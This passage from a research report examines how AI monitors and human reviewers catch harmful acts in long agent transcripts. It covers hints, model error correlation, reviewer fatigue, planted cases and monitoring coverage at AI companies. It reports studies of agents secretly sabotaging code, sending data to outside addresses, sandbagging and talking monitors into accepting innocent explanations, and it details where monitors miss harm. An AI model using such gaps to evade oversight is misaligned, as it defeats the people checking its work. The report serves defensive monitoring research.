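The reminders helped monitors catch the obvious acts, but they didn't help with the firewall attacks when 300,000 tokens of harmless work came both before and after. This may be because a reminder prompts the model to assess the action it has just read, and it can then use that assessment when it reaches its verdict. That would be enough for a command that sends data to a strange address, but judging a firewall change also requires knowing what the task allowed.

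More specific prompts may do better. Xu's monitors became much more accurate when one sentence added to their prompt told them to check the kind of detail. The same sentence left accuracy at chance in a control test where the transcript contained no usable evidence. It therefore helped monitors use available evidence, which a general increase in suspicion would not have done.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, had software write a separate hint for each step of a transcript. The hints came from three sources:

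- a graph linking related steps, such as one that writes a file and a later one that runs it;
- security scanners that flag things like exposed passwords;
- a list of operations the task permits, which a model drew up from the task description.

Six inexpensive monitors reviewed 1,037 attack transcripts from MonitoringBench using the extract-and-evaluate method. At a 5% false-positive rate, the hints raised the hit rate for five of the six, by up to 19 percentage points. Even so, one of the best hit rates was only 51.8%, from Qwen3.6-Flash.

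Claude Opus 5 sorted 1,200 of the misses that occurred without hints.

| What went wrong without hints | Misses | Caught with hints |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor didn't notice the harmful act | 621 | 24% |
| It noticed only part of the act | 34 | 21% |
| It described the act but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 23% |
| It recognised the attack but scored it too low | 272 | 32% |

When hints pointed monitors to the right step, the monitors rarely overlooked an act completely, but most of the acts they had overlooked without hints still scored too low to be flagged. The experiment didn't vary transcript length, so it is unclear whether hints would help more or less in a run of 500,000 tokens.

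The wording matters too, and the best wording depends on the model. Ben-Levi and colleagues also tried hints describing how the agent might be deceiving the monitor, on 200 harmful and 200 harmless transcripts. A sceptical version raised GPT-5.4 mini's hit rate from 43% to 60%. GPT-4.1 mini's hit rate rose from 18% to 31% with a neutral version but fell to 14% with the sceptical one. A 5% false-positive rate on 200 harmless transcripts depends on only ten transcripts, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

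### What training suggests about the cause

Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on one-line attacks and on artificial company records, in separate runs. Like the reminders, both kinds of training helped with obvious attacks but not with the firewall attacks. The improvement on obvious attacks was large after training on one-line attacks and slight after training on company records.

Even the gains may be overstated. The one-line attacks came with the same instructions as the test, so the model practised almost exactly the task it was tested on. The results for company records come from the type of record that worked best on the obvious attacks, and adding more varied records didn't help. Martin and Roger don't expect either dataset to improve monitoring much in real use.

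They do take the large gain on similar attacks as evidence that models can classify long transcripts better than they do by default. This fits the other results well for obvious acts. A monitor can find such an act when the transcript ends right after it, when a reminder follows it, or when the monitor has been trained on similar acts, so it has the ability but doesn't use it when reading a long transcript without this help.

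The monitors' failures on the firewall attacks are harder to explain. The monitors did better on these attacks in short transcripts, so they had some ability to recognise them, but neither reminders nor training restored that ability in long transcripts. Perhaps the monitor has to connect the change with its task, and the surrounding work makes this harder. If so, putting the task and the change side by side, as extraction does, should help more than another reminder to be vigilant. Nobody seems to have tried this on the padded firewall transcripts.

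### What rotation can do for models

Rotating human monitors gives the first person a rest and brings in a second who looks at the material differently. Rest doesn't help a model, and if it restarts with a clear context and reads the same transcript, it will probably make most of the same mistakes. Only switching to another model brings in a different set of errors, and that would work equally well at any time of day.

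Alternating between two models gives the average of their hit rates. If one catches 80% of harmful transcripts and the other 70%, and each reads half, together they catch 75%. Alternation is more useful against a harm that recurs. Suppose an agent weakens the same setting in ten runs, and one monitor never recognises this while the other catches it 70% of the time. The first monitor alone would miss all ten. If the second reads five of the runs and its misses are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of catching at least one.

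For a harm that happens once, both models have to read the same transcript. If each misses a share m of harmful transcripts, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 30% of cases, both miss 9% when their errors are independent and 19.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The value of a second monitor therefore depends heavily on how often different models make the same mistakes.

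### How often models make the same mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

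More recent research measures what this does to panels of models acting as judges. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, with a range from 0.16 to 0.60. By a standard formula, n judges with an average correlation r are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

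independent ones, which here is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. On one of the datasets, the panel's majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The average correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models was only 0.07.

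| Correlation | Where it comes from | Both miss, if each misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 9.0% |
| 0.07 | A frontier model and a small open one | 10.5% |
| 0.39 | Average pair among nine judges | 17.2% |
| 0.56 | Average pair among GPT, Claude and Grok | 20.8% |

The second row makes weak partners look better than they are. The small models were right only 66% of the time on a task where guessing would give 50%, so they would probably miss far more than 30%. A monitor whose errors are unrelated to a good monitor's is easy to find if it doesn't have to be accurate.

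All these correlations come from short questions. The closest evidence on agent transcripts is Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), in which 16 models rated the severity of failures inserted into 2,904 coding sessions. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 among Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Averaging ratings from two different models almost always beat asking the same model twice.

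But the gains at the top were small. On a ten-point scale, the average error was 0.90 for GPT-5.5 alone and 0.85 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together. Apollo Research chose the best combinations using the same data it tested them on, which exaggerates the difference. The reference scores also came from several models, which might partly explain why an average of several models matches them more closely.

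### Whether a second model catches more

*Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* reports that combinations of monitors were better than single monitors at finding hidden flaws in code. All 12 monitors were versions of GPT-4.1 mini with different prompts or training. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, tested 24 open models from nine separately developed families on the same kind of task and reached a less encouraging conclusion.

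Jha measured the area under the curve for false-positive rates up to 10%, scaled so that guessing scores 0.05 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best single monitor scored 0.803 and the best pair scored 0.808, a difference that could be due to chance. When Jha selected combinations on one set of attacks and tested them on another, the best single monitor did slightly better than any of the combinations. Pairing monitors from different model families gave no measurable benefit over pairing monitors from the same family.

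The two papers differ mostly in what they compare a combination against. Jha tried several prompts on one model and found the best combination scored 0.226, well above the ordinary prompt's 0.149 but slightly below the best single prompt's 0.228. Combining monitors can protect an operator who doesn't know which one is best, but an operator who has tested them can use the best one alone. These tests used single pieces of code, though, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters. A second model might add more on long transcripts if different models lose track of different parts.

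Asking the same model again can still help if it is small and its answers vary. When Ben-Levi and colleagues averaged five verdicts on the same extract instead of using one, Qwen3.6-Flash's hit rate rose from 51% to 60% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 43% to 49%. Apollo Research found that the largest models gained little from repetition, because their scores were already stable.

### The second monitor's false positives

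If either monitor can flag a transcript, adding a second one increases false positives as well as hits. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless transcripts will together flag 2.0% if their errors are independent and 1.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Across 100,000 harmless transcripts, the second monitor adds about 500 to 1,000 false positives, which take roughly 80 to 165 hours to read at ten minutes each.

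For a fair comparison, the pair should have the same total false-positive rate as the single monitor. The last column estimates the pair's hit rate after raising both thresholds to match that rate. The estimate makes the usual assumption that suspicion scores have equal spread, and also assumes that the two monitors' misses are as correlated as their false positives.

| | Hits with 1% false positives each | Hits with 1% in total |
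|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 70% | 70% |
| Two monitors, independent errors | 91% | 85% |
| Two monitors, correlation of 0.5 | 80.5% | 76% |

At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the amount of reading raises the hit rate by about six percentage points. A better prompt or model could easily raise it more.

Operators can instead average the two scores, which may work better if both monitors score most harmful transcripts as at least slightly suspicious. They first have to put the scores on a common scale. In one of Apollo Research's examples, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference score was 2 out of 10, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a 1 and GPT-5.4 Nano gave an 8.

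A majority vote among models is usually a poor choice for catching rare harms. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody can tell which model to believe without knowing the answer. In monitoring, a person can check flags that only one model raised, as long as there aren't too many.

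### An order for a fixed budget

Suppose the operator can use 1.5 million tokens to monitor each 500,000-token transcript. That is enough for five cumulative readings, or for one reading by each of three models, but there are better places to start. After each step below, the operator should repeat the padded tests at the same total false-positive rate and keep the change only if the hit rate rises.

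1. **Choose the best single monitor and prompt.** This costs almost nothing per transcript once testing is over. Jha found that changing the prompt alone could raise one model's score more than threefold. The prompt should name specific checks, and reminders after tool calls are cheap enough to test at the same time.
2. **Add chunk scores to the whole reading.** With background, the chunks bring the total to 1.05 million tokens. If a harm depends on a known rule, extraction may be a better use of those tokens.
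3. **Have a different model score the chunks.** This uses no more tokens than having the first model do it, but the second model has to be good at finding the relevant harms. A different company's name is not enough.
4. **Add earlier readings.** Readings at 150,000 and 300,000 tokens would use the remaining 450,000. They make most sense if the tests show that the monitor still misses acts in the first half or the middle. If its misses are spread evenly, a whole reading by the second model may be worth the small overrun.
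5. **Train a monitor last.** Training needs many labelled transcripts, and so far the gains have not carried over to subtler attacks.

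## Organising human review of agent transcripts

No matter how an operator arranges the monitors, people have to judge what the monitors flag. Recent experiments suggest that people do this badly, although most participants were approving an agent's work as they went along, not reviewing it as a job.

### Developers approving an agent's work

In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), over 100 developers spent about five hours on a coding task with an AI agent that was secretly sabotaging it. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or MiniMax-M2.7. Ninety-four percent of the developers failed to detect the sabotage. According to a newsletter article on the study, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, the 107 developers built an online shop in five stages while the agent tried to send made-up personal data to an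 outside address. The malicious code ended up in the project in 83 of the 88 sessions without a monitor.

In the other 19 sessions, a cheaper model watched the agent and displayed warnings. It correctly flagged 16 of the attempts, but developers accepted the malicious code in nine of those 16 sessions. With so few sessions, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 33% to 77%. In six of the nine, the developers had barely looked at the code. Even a developer in the study who questioned an outside address approved it when the agent said it kept internal and external services separate.

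Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of a smaller decision, whether to let an agent run a single command. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

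This looks like a vigilance decrement, but the testers who got through 50 requests may just have been the ones who approved fastest. Anthropic also does not report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so we cannot distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a change in criterion. The company published the test in support of a product change that replaced most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

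*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses far more decisions, 409,000 in total, but they come from a browser game with less realistic conditions. Players approved or rejected an agent's commands against the clock, and the average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed threats less often as they worked through the first few commands, then more often again towards the end of a session. The game is too short to show much about fatigue, and players may have rushed to fit in a few more commands before time ran out.

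About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to expect them, so they had good reason to be suspicious. They often rejected safe commands too, blocking a routine command that clears old build files 45% of the time. Threats are much rarer in real work, and developers have no warning that one is coming, so the game may overstate how alert people would be.

The command that players missed most often looked ordinary, but the log just above it showed that it would send data to an outside address. Players approved it 64.7% of the time. They seem to have judged the command without reading the context. This mistake is the most relevant to transcripts because a reviewer could miss the login change in message 96 of the billing run in the same way.

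Reviewers may not realise when they have missed a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail visibly, but they often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. An operator therefore can't use reviewers' confidence in place of a measured hit rate.

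### Reviewers looking for sabotage

People who know they are looking for sabotage can still do poorly. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human researcher stand in for a misaligned AI. The researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions, each designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five auditors then performed 104 audits of the project records. They could read the final report, the code and a log of commands and file changes, use AI assistants and run their own experiments. They had 90 minutes per record and knew that about half were sabotaged.

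The auditors' suspicion ratings had an AUC of 0.59, not significantly better than guessing. At a 50% suspicion threshold, they flagged 55% of the sabotaged records and 35% of the honest ones, a d′ of about 0.5. They fully identified only 17% of the planted flaws. Honest research also contains mistakes and odd choices, so an auditor who finds a flaw still has to decide whether it was deliberate.

People did much better when the sabotage was obvious and software had already ranked the transcripts. Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to hide it (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). An automated auditor tested these and two benign models in about 2,100 transcripts. Its summary reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher then read some of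 the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour, and correctly classified all five models as saboteurs or benign within the two hours allowed.

The automated auditor had usually detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of results. A person can make up for this kind of failure with fairly little effort by reading the highest-scoring transcripts instead of relying on the summary. But this was a single audit by one experienced researcher, and it gives little idea of how well people would find subtle sabotage.

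None of these studies measured how reviewers' detection changes over hours of transcript reading. The coding sessions lasted five hours, but the developers were writing software, and the published results cover only whole sessions. Shenoy and colleagues recorded results at 30, 60 and 90 minutes. The AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.56 to 0.59, which could be chance. Each auditor was also learning more about the same record, which could hide any loss of attention. For longer periods, an operator has to rely on findings from other kinds of work or measure its own reviewers.

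### Why rare harm is easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as visible. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this "low-prevalence effect" in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects.

| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

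Later experiments by Wolfe's group traced the effect to a stricter criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity. A stricter criterion can be rational when targets are rare, but a change this large would cause too many misses in a search for sabotage.

The low-prevalence effect doesn't require a long watch. A break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but almost everything in the queue will still be harmless.

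The experiments with agents are consistent with this effect. People missed about a third of threats in the game, where threats were common, and 86% in Anthropic's test, where a single dangerous command appeared among many ordinary ones. But the game's players had also been warned about threats, so the difference can't be attributed to prevalence alone.

### How false alarms fill the queue

A monitor filters out most of the harmless transcripts, so harmful ones make up a larger share of what the human reviewer sees. How much this helps depends mainly on the monitor's false-positive rate. The table assumes a monitor that catches 80% of harmful transcripts.

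| Harmful share of all transcripts | Harmful share of flags, 5% false positives | Harmful share of flags, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.8% |

If one transcript in a thousand is harmful and the monitor has a 5% false-positive rate, the share of harmful transcripts in the reviewer's queue is close to the lowest prevalence that Wolfe and colleagues tested. Reducing the false-positive rate to 1% moves that share closer to the middle of their range, which could improve the reviewer's hit rate as well as save time.

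The reviewer's misses can also cancel out an improvement in the monitor. Suppose an operator lowers the threshold so that the monitor flags 90% of harmful transcripts instead of 80%. If the extra false alarms reduce the share of flagged harmful transcripts that the reviewer recognises from 84% to 75%, the whole system still catches about 67% of harmful transcripts.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) studied this trade-off by repeating METR's tests on the MALT transcripts with newer monitors, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitors caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the sandbagging. Catching more meant accepting more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that these monitors are unsuitable when an operator must catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

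That second use has limits too. If an operator knows only that the false-positive rate is between 4.5% and 5.5%, that range of one percentage point is ten times as large as a prevalence of 0.1%, so the estimate would be almost useless for judging how much harm there is.

Human reviewers who raise many false alarms cause the same problem for whoever investigates next. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of 10,000 records were sabotaged, their auditors would flag about 55 sabotaged records and 3,435 honest ones, so only 1.6% of their flags would be correct.

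### Shift length, breaks and rotation

Mackworth's observers kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. European aviation rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing. In a four-month field study published in 2023, Buser and colleagues let some screeners at an international airport continue for up to an hour. These screeners' hit rate held steady when the workload was low or average, but when it was high, they inspected images faster and missed more as time went on.

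For transcript review, this suggests that pressure to clear the queue could do more harm than working a few extra minutes. Half an hour between breaks is a sensible starting point for short, repetitive decisions about flags. A reviewer following a complicated chain of events should probably finish it before taking a break, because the details they forget could matter more than the attention they regain.

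Written notes make breaks less disruptive, and reviewers may need them even when working without a break. Shenoy's auditors wrote down their suspicions every 30 minutes. After half an hour they had fully identified 22 flaws, but their final reports fully identified only 13 of them. Some auditors may have changed their minds, but a running list of findings would at least show a colleague what they had dropped.

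Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call for organisations to rotate the people who oversee agents and train them to recognise fatigue. They base their argument on earlier research into automation and did not test a rota. Changing tasks may give a reviewer some relief, and it is safest to do so between transcripts. A reviewer who hands over at message 120 has to tell the next one about the instructions in message 2 and the login change in message 96, and may not yet know that the login change matters.

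### Reading pace

Software engineers have measured how reading speed affects the number of defects that reviewers find. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed reviews by programmers on a training course and found that 200 lines an hour or fewer was an effective pace. Even at that pace, code reviews found only a little more than half of the defects.

A person reading 200 lines an hour, at ten tokens per line, would take 250 hours to get through 500,000 tokens. Much of a transcript is repetitive output that needs less care, but no operator could afford to have people read many transcripts this way. When METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. According to Hall and Thompson, METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and warned that the AI agents doing the analysis were often unreliable.

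The calculation is more useful for deciding what to show a reviewer. In ten minutes, a person can read about 33 lines of code at the careful pace, or 2,500 words of prose at an ordinary one. Ten minutes per flag is realistic only if the monitor identifies the suspicious message and software shows the user's instructions and the surrounding messages beside it. For the billing run, the reviewer would see the task, the edit that turned off the login records and the closing summary. If the monitor gives only a single score for all 180 messages, the reviewer will need far longer or will skim.

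### Planted cases

Airport screening systems insert images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener straight away that the threat was fake. An operator can do the same by adding transcripts with known harmful content to the reviewers' queue. It can then measure the reviewers' hit rate, which it can't do from their ordinary work because nobody knows what they missed.

Planting harmful transcripts in the review queue also makes harm less rare. If one of 100 flagged transcripts is harmful, adding ten planted ones raises the harmful share from 1% to about 10%. In the tool-search experiment, that difference in prevalence reduced the miss rate from 30% to 16%. If transcript reviewers responded similarly, the ten planted transcripts would be worth the 100 minutes it takes to review them at ten minutes each.

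Wolfe and colleagues later found that a less laborious arrangement also helped. People who had brief practice sessions with common targets and full feedback kept a better threshold for reporting a target when they returned to rare targets without feedback. A reviewer could start the day with a few practice cases, half of them harmful. However, both ideas come from studies of picture searches, and transcripts require much more interpretation.

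Planted cases have to look like real ones. Kucukkurt and Elasky's harmful and harmless runs used different labels for the same kind of command, and reviewers could learn to recognise planted cases from such a difference. The cases also need to vary in difficulty, because someone who catches every deleted backup may still miss a small change to a login setting. The operator needs a private record of what it planted, so that nobody reports an invented incident or dismisses a real one as a test.

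The results take time to become informative. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted cases, their true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. A sample of this size is enough to notice a serious problem, but not to rank individual reviewers.

### Feedback

Feedback can reduce the vigilance decrement, at least in short tasks. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) reports an experiment in which 595 students watched characters flash on a screen and pressed a key only when they saw a zero. The task had five blocks and lasted nine minutes. Everyone had the same ten-second pause between blocks, but about half the students also saw their accuracy on the block they had just finished.

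d′ fell by an average of 0.17 per block without feedback and 0.03 with it, or about 0.7 and 0.1 over the whole task. Both groups had the same rest, so the extra information must have made the difference. But the feedback group had also received scores on other tasks earlier in the two-hour session, so the benefit may have come partly from a general rise in motivation. A sixth of the characters were targets, whereas sabotage should be far rarer in agent transcripts.

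Robison and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which false feedback helped. This suggests that feedback works partly by keeping people engaged, not just by teaching them what to look for. But feedback doesn't always help. Shenoy's auditors learned the correct answer after every audit, and those who had completed more audits did no better. Few auditors completed many audits, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

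In real review, reviewers usually get prompt and reliable feedback only on planted cases. Telling them how many flags they cleared would be easy, but would reward speed. It would be better to show them their hits and false positives on planted and practice cases, and to go through their misses while they still remember their reasoning.

### Independent second readers

Shenoy and colleagues compared one long audit with several shorter audits by different people. The figures below cover the flaws that mattered most to each project's conclusion, with half credit for partly identifying a flaw.

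| Total human time | One reader | Several readers, 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| 90 minutes | 25.2% | 39.0% |

This is the most direct evidence for any of these choices, but it probably overstates the benefit. The researchers counted a flaw as found if any of the readers had named it. A real team would have to pick out the correct suggestions, and on sabotaged records, 64 of the auditors' suggestions matched a planted flaw and 195 did not. The auditors also knew they would have 90 minutes, so they might have used the first 30 differently if that were all they had.

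Adding a second reader helps less if either reader can flag a record alone. With Shenoy's rates and independent errors, two readers would flag 79% of sabotaged records, but also 57% of honest ones. A second reading makes more sense for a small number of serious cases, where the readers can compare specific evidence.

The second reader should write a verdict before seeing anyone else's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. But people may not use an AI audit well even when they have one. Most of Shenoy's auditors had two audits by Claude Opus 4.8. Together, the two AI audits scored 38.2% on the major flaws, while the auditors' final reports scored 25.2%. Two audits can contain more suspicions than one person's report, but the auditors evidently discarded or overlooked some correct ones.

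The second reader can be an AI model. A person paired with Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, compared with 37.9% for two people who each had 90 minutes. Two Fable 5.1 audits with different prompts scored 55.9%. A person is still useful where the operator can't fully trust the model, and the human auditors found one flaw that every model missed.

### A sample day

The schedule below is for one reviewer on a team and allows about ten minutes for each flag. One of the day's nine flags is a planted case, which appears at an unpredictable time.

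| Time | Work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Four practice cases, two of them harmful, with the answer after each | Analogy with picture searches |
| 9:30 | Three flags | Analogy with watchkeeping and airport screening |
| 10:00 | Break | Same analogy |
| 10:15 | Three flags | Same analogy |
| 10:45 | Different work, such as improving the monitor's instructions | Argument for rotation, untested here |
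| 11:30 | Half-hour audit of a serious case, ending with a written verdict | Evidence from research audits |
| 12:00 | Lunch | Ordinary working practice |
| 13:00 | Half-hour audit of a case that a colleague read in the morning, without seeing the verdict | Evidence from research audits |
| 13:30 | Comparison of the two verdicts | Untested |
| 14:00 | Three flags | Analogy with watchkeeping and airport screening |
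| 14:30 | Highest-scoring transcripts that the monitor didn't flag | Evidence from one Anthropic audit of obvious sabotage |
| 15:15 | Results on the planted case and a second look at any miss | Analogy with the nine-minute feedback experiment |

One reviewer handling eight real flags a day would need 126 working days to get through the roughly 1,000 flags in the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts. An operator without enough reviewers for this workload should reduce the monitor's false positives or add a filter before asking people to read faster.

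The planted cases could also show whether reviewers miss more as the day goes on. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in the hit rate from 80% in the morning to 70% in the afternoon, the operator would need a total of about 290 morning cases and 290 afternoon cases. Ten reviewers who each get one planted case a day would take about 59 working days to review that many. The operator should assign cases to mornings and afternoons at random and keep the two sets equally difficult.

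## Checking a whole monitoring system in use

Planted cases in the reviewers' queue test only the last stage of a monitoring system. A check of the whole system also has to count the harm lost before then, including any in activity that the system never covers. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 harmful transcripts:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Transcripts left | Lost at this stage |
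|---|---|---|---|
| The system covers the activity | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| The monitor flags the transcript | 80% | 720 | 180 |
| Later filters keep the flag | 90% | 648 | 72 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 70% | 454 | 194 |

The monitor's hit rate is 80%, but the whole system catches only 45%. Raising the monitor's rate by ten percentage points would bring the system's rate to 51%, and raising the reviewers' rate by ten points would bring it to 52%. The gains are nearly equal, so the operator might as well start with whichever improvement is cheaper.

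A drop at any stage lowers the system's catch rate by the same proportion. If the monitor flags only 40% of long harmful transcripts, the system catches 23% of them. Length could also affect the later stages, because filters and reviewers have more material to check. If the filters keep 80% of the flags on long transcripts and reviewers escalate 50%, the system catches 14%. If a quarter of the harmful transcripts were long, the system would still catch 38% overall, so a single overall figure would hide most of the drop on long transcripts.

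Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if each rate is measured on the cases that reach that stage. Monitors tend to flag the more obvious harm, so reviewers tested on a random set of harmful transcripts may look worse than they are in practice. A more reliable method is to feed known harmful transcripts into the start of the system, without telling the reviewers, and count how many they escalate. This method can't test coverage, because the tester makes sure the system receives every test transcript.

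### How much activity the system covers

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated monitoring coverage at OpenAI. They had access to OpenAI's code and the configuration of its monitors, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July 2026.

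*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used the Responses API, a general interface to OpenAI's models, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions, and it covered only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. If the other stages worked as in the example above, the system would catch 50% of the harm in the Codex traffic and 38% to 47% in the Responses API traffic.

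*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that OpenAI had put the unmonitored share at under 0.1% in March 2026. The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict, because they may be shares of different things. The choice of unit alone can make a large difference. For example, if a company monitors 90 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each but leaves out ten of 500,000 tokens each, it covers 90% of its transcripts but only about 15% of its tokens.

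Harm may also be more common where coverage is poor, such as in new tools that nobody has connected to the monitor yet. If half of all harmful runs happened in the unmonitored tenth of activity, the system in the example would catch 25% of them instead of 45%.

A company might also count a long session as covered when its monitor reads only a sample of it. If the monitor reads a random 40% of a session, it will miss about 60% of the harmful acts that occur in just one place. An assessor should ask what share of each long session the monitor reads and how the company chooses which parts to include.

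### OpenAI's layers

In March, OpenAI's system consisted mainly of one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reviewed sessions after they ended. It read the agents' actions and their reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system with more stages:

- activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for warning signs in a model's internal state;
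- a model that reviews the activity;
- an agent that investigates;
- a further automated investigation;
- a human response.

The investigating stages could help because they can remove false alarms without making the first monitor less sensitive. In the first section's example, raising the threshold to cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lowered the hit rate from 80% to about 53%. If an investigating agent instead discarded 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the correct flags, the false positive rate would also fall to 0.1%, but the hit rate would be 72%.

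It is uncertain whether an investigating agent can do that well. Hall and Thompson cite a warning from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. An investigator with that weakness would tend to discard correct flags when the agent had given a plausible excuse.

The arrangement of the layers also affects how much the system catches. If each layer examines only what the one before it passes on, with hit rates of 95%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 80%, the five together catch 55%. If the probes and the reviewing model both examined everything, and either could start an investigation, the total would rise to 68%, assuming their misses were independent. Investigators would also have more false alarms to handle.

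OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also audits current internal traffic and commissions red-teaming, in which specialists look for weaknesses. Recorded incidents are real, but they include only harm that somebody noticed. Audits of ordinary traffic can reveal harm that everyone missed, but they may require a lot of reading. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful and the system misses 55% of the harmful ones, an auditor who picks transcripts at random has to read about 18,000 on average to find one miss.

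Red-teaming can find weaknesses faster, but the company then has to fix them. According to Cross, OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the outside evaluators have not verified the fixes. An assessor should ask for a retest by someone who didn't make the fixes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Before OpenAI published its October account, GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge how well either company's offline monitoring worked overall. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written or generated to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. It didn't report how many of those flags passed the later filters and reached a person. Anthropic's figure would correspond to the 80% in the example at the start of this section, with nothing published about the next two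 stages.

OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees independently flagged. But employees may notice only obvious harm, so this result may not show how well the monitor catches subtle harm. Suppose half of all harm is obvious, employees report only that half, and the monitor flags all of it and 20% of the rest. The monitor would then flag 100% of what employees report but only 60% of all harm. The result also depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 20 transcripts, a perfect result would be consistent with a true hit rate as low as 84%, even for the kind of harm they report.

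GovAI recommends that companies publish four measurements and make their tests realistic:

1. the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review;
3. the share of those that reviewers escalate;
4. the time between an attack and its detection;
5. synthetic attacks that resemble the attacks a misaligned model might really make.

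The first three recommendations would let an outsider do the calculation at the start of this section. With 90% coverage, 72% of attacks sent to review and 70% of those escalated, the answer is again 45%. The recommendations don't ask for results by transcript length, so a company could follow all five and still not reveal, or even notice, a large drop in performance on long transcripts.

### How realistic the test cases are

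The fifth recommendation may be the hardest to follow. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one monitor on synthetic attacks, and the monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of the successful ones, depending on how they were generated. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) concludes that a low miss rate can give false confidence, and that showing that synthetic attacks are representative of real ones is an unsolved problem. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published results from synthetic attacks, so the problem affects most of the public evidence about monitors.

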